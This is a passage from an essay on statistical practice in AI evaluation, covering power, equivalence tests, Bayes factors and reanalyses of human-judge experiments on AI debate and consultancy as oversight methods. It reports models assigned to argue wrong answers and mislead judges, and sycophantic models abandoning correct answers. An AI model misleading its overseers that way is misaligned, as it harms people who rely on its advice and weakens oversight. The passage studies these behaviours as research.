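Exaggeration does the most harm when combined with publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive or significant results to be published more often than others. If ten teams each ask 100 people about the 55% chatbot, one or two will probably find a significant preference. If only those teams publish, readers will conclude that the preference is large and easy to detect.

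Most papers in this field report no significance test, so publication may depend simply on whether the new system scored higher. Suppose a team asks 100 people to compare its system with an equally good competitor, and publishes whenever more than half prefer its own. It would publish 46% of the time, and in those cases an average of 54% of people would prefer its system. Publishing on this basis exaggerates each result less than publishing only significant results, but it leads to far more reports of improvements that don't exist.

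One common check for publication bias compares effect sizes with sample sizes. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so if those that fall short stay unpublished, small published studies will report larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues ran this check on their rating comparisons and found a slight correlation in that direction (Kendall's tau = −0.07, p = 0.32), but drew no firm conclusion.

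They were right to be cautious, because the check had little power. A rough calculation gives a confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.05, and the test could reliably detect only a correlation of about −0.18 or stronger. These figures are too favourable, because several comparisons came from the same paper and so were not independent. Most of the studies also used similar numbers of items, which makes a correlation harder to detect. In addition, the number of items is a poor measure of precision when most of the error comes from the three raters.

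A significant correlation would also have been ambiguous, because researchers who expect a small difference may collect more ratings, which would produce the same pattern without publication bias. Comparing published results with studies registered in advance would be more informative, since registries also list studies that were never published.

### Why the typical power is still unknown

All of these estimates depend on true differences that nobody has measured. Calculating power from a study's own observed difference doesn't help, because the result only restates the p value. A result with p = 0.05, for example, always comes out at about 50% power. Liu and colleagues substituted differences in ROUGE scores for the true differences and assumed that the systems in every pair really did differ. Power has no meaning for any pair whose systems were equally good.

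Card and colleagues show that the usual design is too weak to detect small differences, but they can't tell what share of studies needed to detect them. The observed differences in their survey had a standard deviation of 12 points. Noise in a typical study would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 10 points for the true differences. Some of the comparisons were therefore probably between systems far enough apart that even a small study could show which was better.

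The samples are also limited. Card and colleagues surveyed one conference and took their noise estimates from six datasets that were public or shared by other researchers. Wei and colleagues had data from one company. The two large audits from 2026 cover language technology conferences, so they leave out most of what AI laboratories publish about their own models.

The older surveys also cover much weaker systems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* argues that as generated text improves, differences become rarer and subtler, so detecting them takes more judgments. If so, a design that was too small in 2019 is probably even less adequate for comparing two of today's best models. Nobody has checked whether raters now disagree more or less than they did, which would change the noise estimates. Researchers could settle this by publishing their raw ratings, so that anyone could calculate each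 study's standard error and the smallest difference it could detect.

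## Telling a true null result from an inconclusive one

Anyone who knows a study's estimate and standard error can work out whether a non-significant result rules out a meaningful difference or was too imprecise to detect one. *Beyond “non-significant” results* recommends equivalence testing for this purpose, and the same idea gives a procedure with three steps:

1. Calculate the confidence interval for the difference, in units that readers can interpret.
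2. Mark the smallest effect of interest on the same scale, on both sides of zero. The range between the two marks is the equivalence margin.
3. See where the interval falls. If it lies entirely inside the margin, the data exclude effects that matter. If it extends beyond the margin, a non-significant result is inconclusive. If it lies inside the margin but doesn't include zero, the effect is small but real.

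The table applies these steps to five invented accuracy comparisons, with a margin of 5 percentage points either way. The 90% interval shows whether the result fits inside the margin, and the 95% interval shows whether it differs from zero at the usual threshold.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | −1.9 to 3.9 | Effects that matter are excluded |
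| 1 | 4 | −5.6 to 7.6 | −6.8 to 8.8 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Small but real |
| 9 | 4 | 2.4 to 15.6 | 1.2 to 16.8 | Real, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 13 | 4 | 6.4 to 19.6 | 5.2 to 20.8 | Large enough to matter |

The top two comparisons have the same estimate and neither is statistically significant, but only the more precise one shows that the difference is unimportant. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, combine these checks in one procedure that tests whether an effect lies below, within or above the margin.

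No study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Lakens (2016) points out in *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER* that researchers can only reject effects large enough to be worthwhile, so a "true null result" always means that the effect is smaller than a stated size.

### The equivalence test step by step

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that adjust the sound of a loudspeaker on request, a small model trained for the task and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o mini. Eleven people rated both models' responses to 30 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with a standard error of 0.069, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.095).

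To test for equivalence, they used a margin of 0.25 points and the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST):

1. Suppose that the small model is really worse by 0.25 points. The estimate is then 0.365 points too high, or 5.3 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. The test rejects this possibility.
2. Suppose that the small model is really better by 0.25 points. The estimate is then 0.135 points too low, or 1.96 standard errors. The chance of an estimate at least that low is 2.5%, so the test rejects this possibility too.
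3. Both p values are below 0.05, so the test finds the models equivalent within 0.25 points. The larger of the two, 0.025, is the p value for the whole procedure.

Running two tests doesn't require a correction here. The true difference can't be above the upper limit and below the lower limit at once, and equivalence requires both tests to succeed, so the risk of a false claim of equivalence stays at 5%.

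Each one-sided test at the 5% level requires the estimate to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit. The estimate passes both tests when its 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin, because that interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, leaving out 5% at each end. In the listening study, the 90% interval runs from +0.002 to +0.229. The 95% interval runs from −0.020 to +0.250, which just touches the margin.

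The 90% interval also lies just above zero, so the small model may be slightly better, and the result is on the border between "effects that matter are excluded" and "small but real". A company that wants to replace the larger model with the small one because it is cheaper only needs to know that the small one isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test checks this and requires only step 1, which the small model passed easily.

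The conclusion is less secure for listeners in general. The analysis allowed for some listeners being harsher than others and some requests being more difficult, but it assumed that every listener had the same average preference between the models. By a rough calculation, if that preference varied across listeners with a standard deviation of more than about 0.15 points, the 90% interval would extend past 0.25 and the result would be inconclusive.

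Two systems can also be equivalent on average without being interchangeable. The published shares of wins and ties imply that listeners rated the two versions differently in half of the 330 trials, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

### Why equivalence usually takes more data

If two systems are exactly equal, an equivalence test needs only slightly more data than a test for a difference of the same size. For 80% power, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for the minimum detectable effect, which means about 9% more judgments. (The 2.93 is 1.645 plus 1.28, because the estimate can now miss on either side.)

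In practice, the gap between the sample sizes needed to detect a difference and to exclude one is much larger, for two reasons. First, the smallest difference that matters is often smaller than the difference researchers hope to find. With success rates near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference takes 388 people per group, but excluding a 5-point difference takes about 1,710, even if the groups are truly equal. Second, systems are rarely exactly equal. If the true difference is 2 points, it is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the study needs about 3,400 people per group.

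A study can also be too small to show equivalence, whatever its result. If 1.645 standard errors exceed the margin, the 90% interval won't fit inside it even when the estimate is zero. For the sceptical judges in the COVID-19 debate experiment, 1.645 standard errors came to about 7.4 points, so the experiment couldn't have shown equivalence within a smaller margin.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that published claims of equivalence rarely meet these requirements. Of 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper copy, performs as well as the original, none stated a margin in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, although they disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within a margin of 2 points would have required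 2,730 questions. However, the formula uses 0.84 where it needs 1.28, so 2,730 questions would give about 60% power for equal models instead of the intended 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 questions.

### A study designed to find no difference

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues planned an equivalence test from the start in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), to find out whether the usual way of rating translated documents detects inconsistency between passages. Ten professional translators scored Korean translations passage by passage, from 0 to 100, with the whole document on screen. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others mixed passages from several, so the level of politeness, for example, could change from one sentence to the next.

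The margin, fixed in advance, was 3 points. Consistent documents scored 1.00 point lower than mixed ones, with a 90% interval from −2.05 to +0.04, which lies inside the margin. The interval rules out any advantage for consistent documents above 0.04 points, a much tighter limit than the margin in the direction that matters. The interval may be too narrow, because the 308 pairs of ratings came from at most 23 documents. But it would still fit inside the margin if the true variance were 3.5 times as large as estimated.

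The study also found a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance but is well below 3 points. Passages shown on their own scored 1.09 points lower than passages in mixed documents, with a 90% interval from −1.65 to −0.52.

One of the study's other results is inconclusive. Kim and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.667 between the system rankings from consistent documents and those from mixed documents. The estimate was 0.778, but its 95% interval ran from 0.539 to 0.911. The abstract nevertheless describes the rankings as statistically equivalent. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that the interval extends below the threshold and rely instead on a comparison of which systems fall into the same groups.

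An equivalence test can't explain why a difference is small. The mixed documents may not have been noticeably inconsistent. To check this, Kim and colleagues showed three other raters 102 pairs of passages and asked which passage in each pair read like the work of a single translator. The raters chose the consistent one in 87.3% of pairs. This positive control, a test of whether an effect appears where it should, shows that readers can notice the inconsistency when asked about it. The null result is therefore evidence about the rating method.

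### Exclusion bounds when nobody set a margin

Many studies report a null result without having chosen a margin. Choosing one afterwards proves little, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. Researchers can instead report an exclusion bound, the narrowest margin that the result would have passed:

exclusion bound = |estimate| + 1.645 × standard error

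The bound is 0.229 rating points for the listening study, 2.05 points for the comparison of consistent and mixed documents, and about 12 percentage points for the sceptical judges. Readers can compare each bound with the smallest effect that matters to them.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) use this method to study what happens when a newer language model replaces an older one as a judge of research proposals. One test measured whether giving both versions a short list of a proposal's known defects brought their scores closer together than giving them a mismatched list. An exploratory analysis of two model families found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations. A replication with a third family and 33 proposals found −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to +0.33.

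The exclusion bound for the replication is 0.43 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang explain in an appendix that a bound this wide makes the result inconclusive rather than null. They are right, since the interval still includes the original effect of 0.21. The replication's planned one-sided test had a calculated power of only about 27% to detect an effect of that size. Elsewhere, the paper calls the result "null" and says the replication killed the original finding, which overstates the evidence.

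With enough data, an exclusion bound can rule out all but very small effects. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether language models can report that someone has altered their internal computations. Across more than 11,000 paired trials, the models' reports were almost exactly as accurate as guessing, and the bound excluded any advantage larger than 0.15 percentage points on the accuracy measure used. A positive control, a model trained to report such changes, detected them almost perfectly.

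### Bayes factors and posterior intervals

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for "no difference", which a p value can't. The Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no difference means the data are four times as probable if there is no difference as under the alternative. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should then give "no difference" a probability of 80%. Researchers often treat values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

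Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, used Bayes factors alongside equivalence tests in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. They moved an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question. This changed one model's rate of giving in by only 0.7 points. The equivalence test excluded changes of 4.5 points or more, a margin fixed in advance, and the Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect. For another comparison, the Bayes factor was only 2.64, which they called inconclusive.

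Calculating a Bayes factor requires an assumption, called a prior, about how large the difference is likely to be if the alternative hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor can depend heavily on this prior. The table shows Bayes factors calculated from the listening study's published estimate and standard error. Each prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation reflects how large a difference is expected under the alternative hypothesis.

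| Standard deviation of the prior, in rating points | Bayes factor in favour of no difference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.6 |

The data slightly favour a difference if the prior under the alternative hypothesis favours small differences, but favour no difference if that prior favours large differences. A wide prior puts much of its probability on large differences that the study didn't find, which counts against the alternative. A software package's default prior, if designed for large effects, can therefore produce apparent evidence for no difference when the real difference is small. Researchers should justify their prior and show how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

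A posterior distribution gives the probability of each size of difference, given the data and the prior. A 95% posterior interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, which many people wrongly believe is true of a 95% confidence interval. For the listening study, a prior that treats all differences as equally likely gives a 95% probability that the small model is better and a 97.5% probability that the difference is under 0.25 points. A bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 0.25 raises the second probability only to about 98%.

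The prior matters much more when data are scarce. The inconclusive comparison in the first table has an estimate of 1 point and a standard error of 4. If all differences are equally likely beforehand, there is a 77% probability that the true difference is under 5 points. With a prior standard deviation of 3 points, the probability is 96%, but that prior alone gives 90%. A reader who sees only the 96% will overestimate how much the study contributed.

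*Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues) recommends both methods instead of relying on a non-significant p value. The two methods can lead to different conclusions because the usual Bayes factor tests whether the difference is exactly zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is small enough to ignore. The second question is more useful for most decisions about language models.

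### Power calculated from the observed effect

Power calculated from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p value, so every non-significant result appears underpowered, however large the study was.

Suppose one study finds a difference of 4 points with a standard error of 8, and another finds 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.8. Both have a p value of 0.62 and an "observed power" of 8%. But the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +20 points in the first study and from −1.2 to +2.0 in the second. The first result is inconclusive because its interval includes large differences in both directions, while the second excludes a difference of 5 points.

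Researchers can describe a finished study's sensitivity by reporting its minimum detectable effect, as Zhang and Yang do, because that effect doesn't depend on the observed difference.

### "Significant here, not significant there"

Gupta and colleagues' data show why a difference between two effects needs its own test. In a version of their experiment where the user proposed a specific answer, moving the format instruction made Llama-3.1-8B give in 4.6 points less often (p = 0.003) and Qwen3-4B 4.8 points less often (p = 0.26). The effect on Qwen3-4B was slightly larger but not significant, because the estimate was less precise.

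Conversely, there can be strong evidence that two effects differ even when the evidence for each is weak. In a multiple-choice version, moving the instruction raised one model's rate of giving in by 19.0 points (barely significant) and lowered another's by 7.8 (not significant). A direct test of the difference between these effects gave p = 0.006, much stronger evidence than either result alone.

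The same check applies to replications. In Zhang and Yang's study, the original result and the replication differ by about 0.30 standard deviations, with a calculated 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.74, so the two results are compatible with the same true effect.

### A high p value read as sameness

The p value depends on how large the estimate is relative to its standard error, so a very imprecise study can easily produce a high p value. If 5 of 10 people succeed with one model and 5 of 10 with another, the p value is 1, the highest possible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −44 to +44 percentage points.

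This mistake is common even in leading journals. Fitzgerald (2024) found 279 claims of no effect in the abstracts of 158 articles in the top five economics journals between 2020 and 2023, all based on non-significant results. More than 72% made the claim without qualification.

### Who should set the margin

A wide margin makes equivalence easier to show, so readers have reason to distrust a margin chosen by researchers who hope to show equivalence. In the listening study, three of the five authors work for Bang & Olufsen, which makes the sound system. The researchers chose their margin of 0.25 points in advance, according to the paper, but a margin of 0.2 points would have made the result inconclusive.

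Stylianou and colleagues defend their margin of 0.25 points as stricter than a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44 points. That rule is so lenient that, by the conversion described earlier, two systems count as equivalent even if people prefer one of them 64% of the time. A margin of 0.25 points still allows a split of about 58 to 42. Careless raters also make margins based on standard deviations more lenient, because they increase the spread of the ratings.

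Kim and colleagues' 3 points correspond to about 0.2 standard deviations. They add that this is less than the typical disagreement between annotators, which is a weak argument because averaging many ratings removes most of that disagreement. Three points is a lot for someone ranking translation systems, since eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring entries were smaller in the study's ranking based on consistent documents.

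One solution is for someone other than the researcher to set the margin. Drug regulators do this for generic medicines, whose average absorption must match the original's within fixed limits. Singh applied the same 2-point margin to the claims in the audit, which prevents exceptions for particular claims, but 2 points may be trivial on one test and serious on another. Ferrara reported only an exclusion bound so that the conclusion wouldn't depend on a threshold the researcher had selected. But researchers can't use a bound alone to decide how large a study to run, and whoever uses the result must still decide whether the effects it doesn't rule out matter.

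Whoever will act on the result or be harmed by a mistake is usually the best person to choose the margin. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more harmful than the old one benefits from a wide margin, so a regulator or another outsider should set it. When nobody suitable is available, researchers can register a margin and their reasons for it before collecting data, and publish the exclusion bound so that others can apply a stricter margin.

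### What to report

A report of a null result should include:

- the estimate in meaningful units, with its 90% and 95% intervals
- the margin, the reasons for it, and who set it and when
- the result of the equivalence test, or an exclusion bound if nobody set a margin in advance
- the numbers of raters, items and judgments, and how the standard error allows for repeated judgments by the same person or of the same item
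- the minimum detectable effect, calculated from the standard error
- any positive control
- the prior, if the analysis is Bayesian, and results under other priors
- the individual judgments, so that others can repeat the analysis.

The conclusion should then match the kind of result. The examples below use figures from earlier in the section.

| Result | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
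| Effects that matter are excluded | "Any difference is smaller than our margin of 3 points (90% interval −2.05 to +0.04)." | "There is no difference." |
| Inconclusive | "We can't tell whether the systems differ by an amount that matters. The data are compatible with differences from −7 to +9 points." | "The systems performed equally well." |
| Small but real | "Isolated passages scored about 1 point lower, which is less than the 3 points we consider important." | "Context makes a highly significant difference." |
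| No margin set in advance | "The data exclude effects of 0.43 standard deviations or more." | "The conditions are equivalent." |

*Magnitude Based Inference in R and SAS* (2020) also advises against calling an effect "likely" or "very likely" based on these tests, and recommends terms such as "compatible" and "inconclusive". Researchers who want to say how probable an effect is need a posterior distribution and a prior they can defend.

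## Experiments in which people judge AI debates and AI advice

Some null results from experiments on AI oversight are precise enough to rule out a useful benefit, while others are inconclusive. The experiments have also found significant differences, but their meaning depends heavily on what the researchers compared. Nearly all of these experiments study debate, advice from a single model, or both.

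### How debate and consultancy work

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers. They usually write their opening arguments at the same time and then respond to each other for a few rounds. A judge who couldn't reliably answer the question alone reads the exchange, sometimes asks questions, and picks an answer. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate rewards honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

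In consultancy, the judge questions a single model, which the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. They describe it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a person rates a model that may be misleading them.

A judge who always believes a consultant that argues for the correct answer half the time scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so it is right as often as it would be in normal use. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, which is much harder to beat.

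### The first studies with human judges

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw quotations selected by human writers, and others saw the quotations and one written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

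That null result is informative. For about half of the questions, the paper reports an accuracy of 73.3% with quotations alone and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. If each of the study's 1,472 published questions received three judgments per condition, the interval for the effect of the arguments runs from about −4 to +1 percentage points. Even if the true variance were twice as large, the interval would exclude a gain of more than about 2 points. The result applies only to hurried readers and one round of arguments.

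*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) then added counter-arguments and again found no significant effect. This study had only 16 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, a study of this size could reliably detect only an average effect of about 6 points or more, however many questions each judge answered. The paper's conclusion that debate "is not a helpful format" for such questions is therefore too strong.

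Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely and recruited human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Debate now had a significant advantage over consultancy. The researchers added consultancy four months after debate, when judges had more practice, which may have made debate's advantage look smaller than it was. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they found no difference between the methods, and suggested that the model was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

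*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. They trained 30 judges and kept 21, selecting them for clear explanations and agreement with other judges rather than for accuracy.

| Study | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
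|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19, who also debated | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |

Another line of work began with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people could freely question an AI assistant before answering hard questions. They did better than either unaided people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* later reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. A simple strategy of answering when they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer could explain much of the participants'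 success, but that strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

### How far judges follow a single adviser

The COVID-19 experiment described earlier had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Across all judges, accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a difference of 10.1 percentage points with a calculated interval of about 4 to 16 points. From the table Rahman and colleagues published, judges were right in 83.9% of the consultancy sessions in which the consultant was right and 37.4% of those in which the consultant was wrong.

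These figures can be used to estimate how debate would compare with a better adviser. If judges reacted the same way to one that was right 75% of the time, they would be right in about 72% of cases (0.75 × 83.9% + 0.25 × 37.4%), slightly more than the 70.1% they achieved with debate. The two methods break even when the adviser is right about 70% of the time, though the data are compatible with anything from 58% to 82%. The estimate also assumes that an honestly mistaken adviser is as convincing as one told to defend a wrong answer.

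In the same table, mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate after debate. But when the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges were right only 28.6% of the time, compared with 46.8% for sceptical judges. So debate may have helped mainstream judges more because they were easier to mislead without it. This comparison was chosen after seeing the data, and the published test of whether debate's benefit depends on prior belief was not significant (odds ratio 1.55, interval 0.87 to 2.74).

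### People with an assistant against the assistant alone

Study 1 of *Confirmation bias* tested something close to open consultancy. Each of 192 people answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered each question on their own, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four, and they told participants that the model was usually right.

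The researchers predicted that people with the model would beat the model alone, and calculated that they had 85% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The published interval implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so 0.2 corresponds to about 4 points. Assisted people instead scored about 4 points lower than the model, a significant difference (71% against 75%, p = 0.007). They would have done better to accept every answer the model gave, so it would be wrong to report the result only as a failure to find a benefit.

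The losses and gains can be calculated from the published figures. On questions the model got right, people were right about 82% of the time, so rejecting good answers lowered their overall accuracy by about 13 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, they were right 37.5% of the time, which raised it by about 9 points. These two rates are very close to those for right and wrong consultants in the COVID-19 experiment, though the questions and models were different.

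Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 conversations it represents, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both.

### Showing arguments for both sides

Half of the participants in Study 1 also read an argument for each answer before questioning the model. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half. The calculated interval for this 4-point difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the arguments may have lowered scores slightly or raised them substantially. The 85% power did not apply to this comparison, which had 80% power only for a difference of about 8 points and about 28% power for the 4 points observed. Reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take nearly 800 people.

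The group without arguments scored significantly below the model and the group with arguments did not, but comparing significance levels can't show that the arguments helped. The planned test, which compared how much each group improved, was not significant (p = 0.43).

The arguments did seem to make people less deferential. Those who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong (p < 0.001). If the arguments help people catch errors, the benefit should appear on these questions. But each person saw only one of them, leaving 96 answers per group and a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points. A significant result from so little data probably overstates the benefit. People who read the arguments were also significantly worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy. It therefore remains unclear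 whether a short debate helps someone who already has a fairly reliable assistant.

### A precise null result for research guidelines

Study 2 gave 106 paid freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. People with a list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.19).

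The researchers had simulated the study in advance and expected 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points, but the study was much more precise than that. The published standard deviations, 6 points with the lists and 4 without, give a minimum detectable effect of just under 3 points and an interval for the gain from about −3 to +1 points. The result therefore excludes a gain of much more than 1 point from these lists.

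A sample of 106 people could achieve this because each answered 48 questions and their scores were unusually similar. The planned power implies an expected standard deviation of about 13 points. Among ten other people who worked without AI, the standard deviation was 12 points. Scores were probably similar because everyone saw the same AI answers, and anyone who accepted them all would have scored 75%. The interval is narrow partly because people deferred to the AI, and it might be wider for people who relied on the AI less.

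The ten people without AI scored 73% on average, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. But with such a small group, the interval for the difference from the group that saw only GPT-4's answers runs from about −10 to +8 points. The ten people were also recruited separately, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the AI helped or harmed.

A further analysis, planned in advance, suggests that the lists did slight harm. It used people's stated probabilities, which contain more information than right or wrong answers. People with the lists gained less confidence in the correct answers (p = 0.010). Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points useful, so better lists might give a different result.

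### A larger experiment on debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, although the groups in the results tables add up to 493. Each person judged one question about a scientific or technological development, such as 3D-printed organs. They chose between two statements, saw a debate or talked to a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft.

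Assuming a medium effect, the researchers calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 for each combination of experiment and prior belief. That calculation was for testing an interaction, which is whether differences between the five experiments depend on what people believed beforehand. The paper's main conclusions depend on smaller comparisons. With 92 people in the basic debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, the minimum detectable difference in final accuracy is about 21 points. Detecting 10 points would take about 390 people per group.

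Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The published percentages translate into these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 34 | 23 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong before and after | 35 | 23 |
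| Total | 92 | 80 |

There is good evidence that people improved after a debate. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 changed it for the better, which gives a p value of 0.003 before correction.

### Is debate better than consultancy?

Comparing the two groups is harder because they started 10 points apart. Debate was ahead by about 9 points in final accuracy, with a calculated interval from −6 to +24, and by about 19 points in change from the starting accuracy, with an interval from 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. Only the second interval excludes zero, so whether the result is significant depends on the measure used.

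In the consultancy group, 60% of people had correct general beliefs, compared with 51% in the debate group, which explains part of the consultancy group's initial lead. Chance may explain the rest, since the interval for the initial gap runs from about −25 to +5 points. The paper describes randomly assigning people to questions, but not to debate or consultancy, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

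If the debate group started low by chance, some of its rise was probably a return to normal. Subtracting initial scores adds the whole 10-point starting gap to debate's advantage, although initial answers only partly predicted final ones. Regression estimates how much of that gap would remain at the end. A 10-point gap at the start predicts a gap of about 3.6 points at the end, so the adjusted advantage for debate is 8.9 + 3.6, or about 12 points, with an interval from −2 to +27. Subtraction gave the widest of the three intervals because the correlation between initial and final answers was only 0.36.

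In two of the other experiments, people judged a debate alone before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Adding their pre-discussion answers brings the number of debate judges to 324. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with a calculated interval from 5 to 16. The gain in the basic debate group was therefore probably an overestimate, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence that accuracy rises after a debate.

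| Advantage of debate over consultancy, in points | Basic debate group (92 people) | All three debate groups (324 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 (−6 to +24) | 10 (−2 to +22) |
| Final accuracy, adjusted by regression | 12 (−2 to +27) | 11 (−1 to +23) |
| Change in accuracy | 19 (2 to 36) | 13 (−3 to +28) |

With the larger group, the starting points are less than 3 points apart and the three estimates nearly agree. All three intervals now include zero. They remain wide because the consultancy group still has only 80 people, and adding more debate judges can't make up for that. The best estimate is an advantage of about 10 points, but these data alone don't establish that an advantage exists.

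Carro and colleagues still have a reasonable case for preferring debate. People who talked to a consultant were as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate, confidence rose less and accuracy improved. Each participant judged only one question, which avoids repeated judgments by the same person, and the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Their tables are also detailed enough to make these recalculations possible.

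The paper's highest accuracy for human judges comes from combining their answers. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate, and the majority answer was right in 62.5% of the groups. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, so the result is what we would expect from the individual answers and adds no new evidence about debate. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

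AI judges would have been a poor substitute for the people in these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 85.3% before the debates and 79.0% after them, though the drop was not statistically significant. Many of the facts were probably already in its training data, so it had less to gain from the debates.

### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

In another experiment, 89 people judged a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. The debaters had to argue consistently with a general position on the topic, so the debate could plausibly help people answer the second question. For example, someone persuaded that supersonic passenger flights existed in the 1970s should also give a better answer about an accident in 2000.

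Final accuracy was 58.4% in the group that answered a related question and 57.6% in the basic debate group, which answered the debated question. The difference (basic debate minus related question) was −0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3, and the paper says this suggests that the benefit transfers to related questions. But the interval also includes accuracy 13 points lower on the related question. Accuracy on the debated question was less than 8 points above guessing, so the data are compatible with no transfer at all. Even if the true loss were zero, a study would need about 1,200 people per group to show that it is smaller than 5 points.

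It is more informative to compare these people's accuracy with what it would have been without a debate. Carro and colleagues found that it was not significantly different from guessing, with an interval from 49% to 67%. Across all five experiments, the initial answers people gave before seeing any debate were right 49.3% of the time, about 9 percentage points less than the answers people gave to a related question after a debate. The calculated interval for this difference runs from about −2 to +20 points. This is some evidence of transfer, but it is inconclusive and assumes that the final questions were about as hard as the initial ones.

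### The comparison that is still missing

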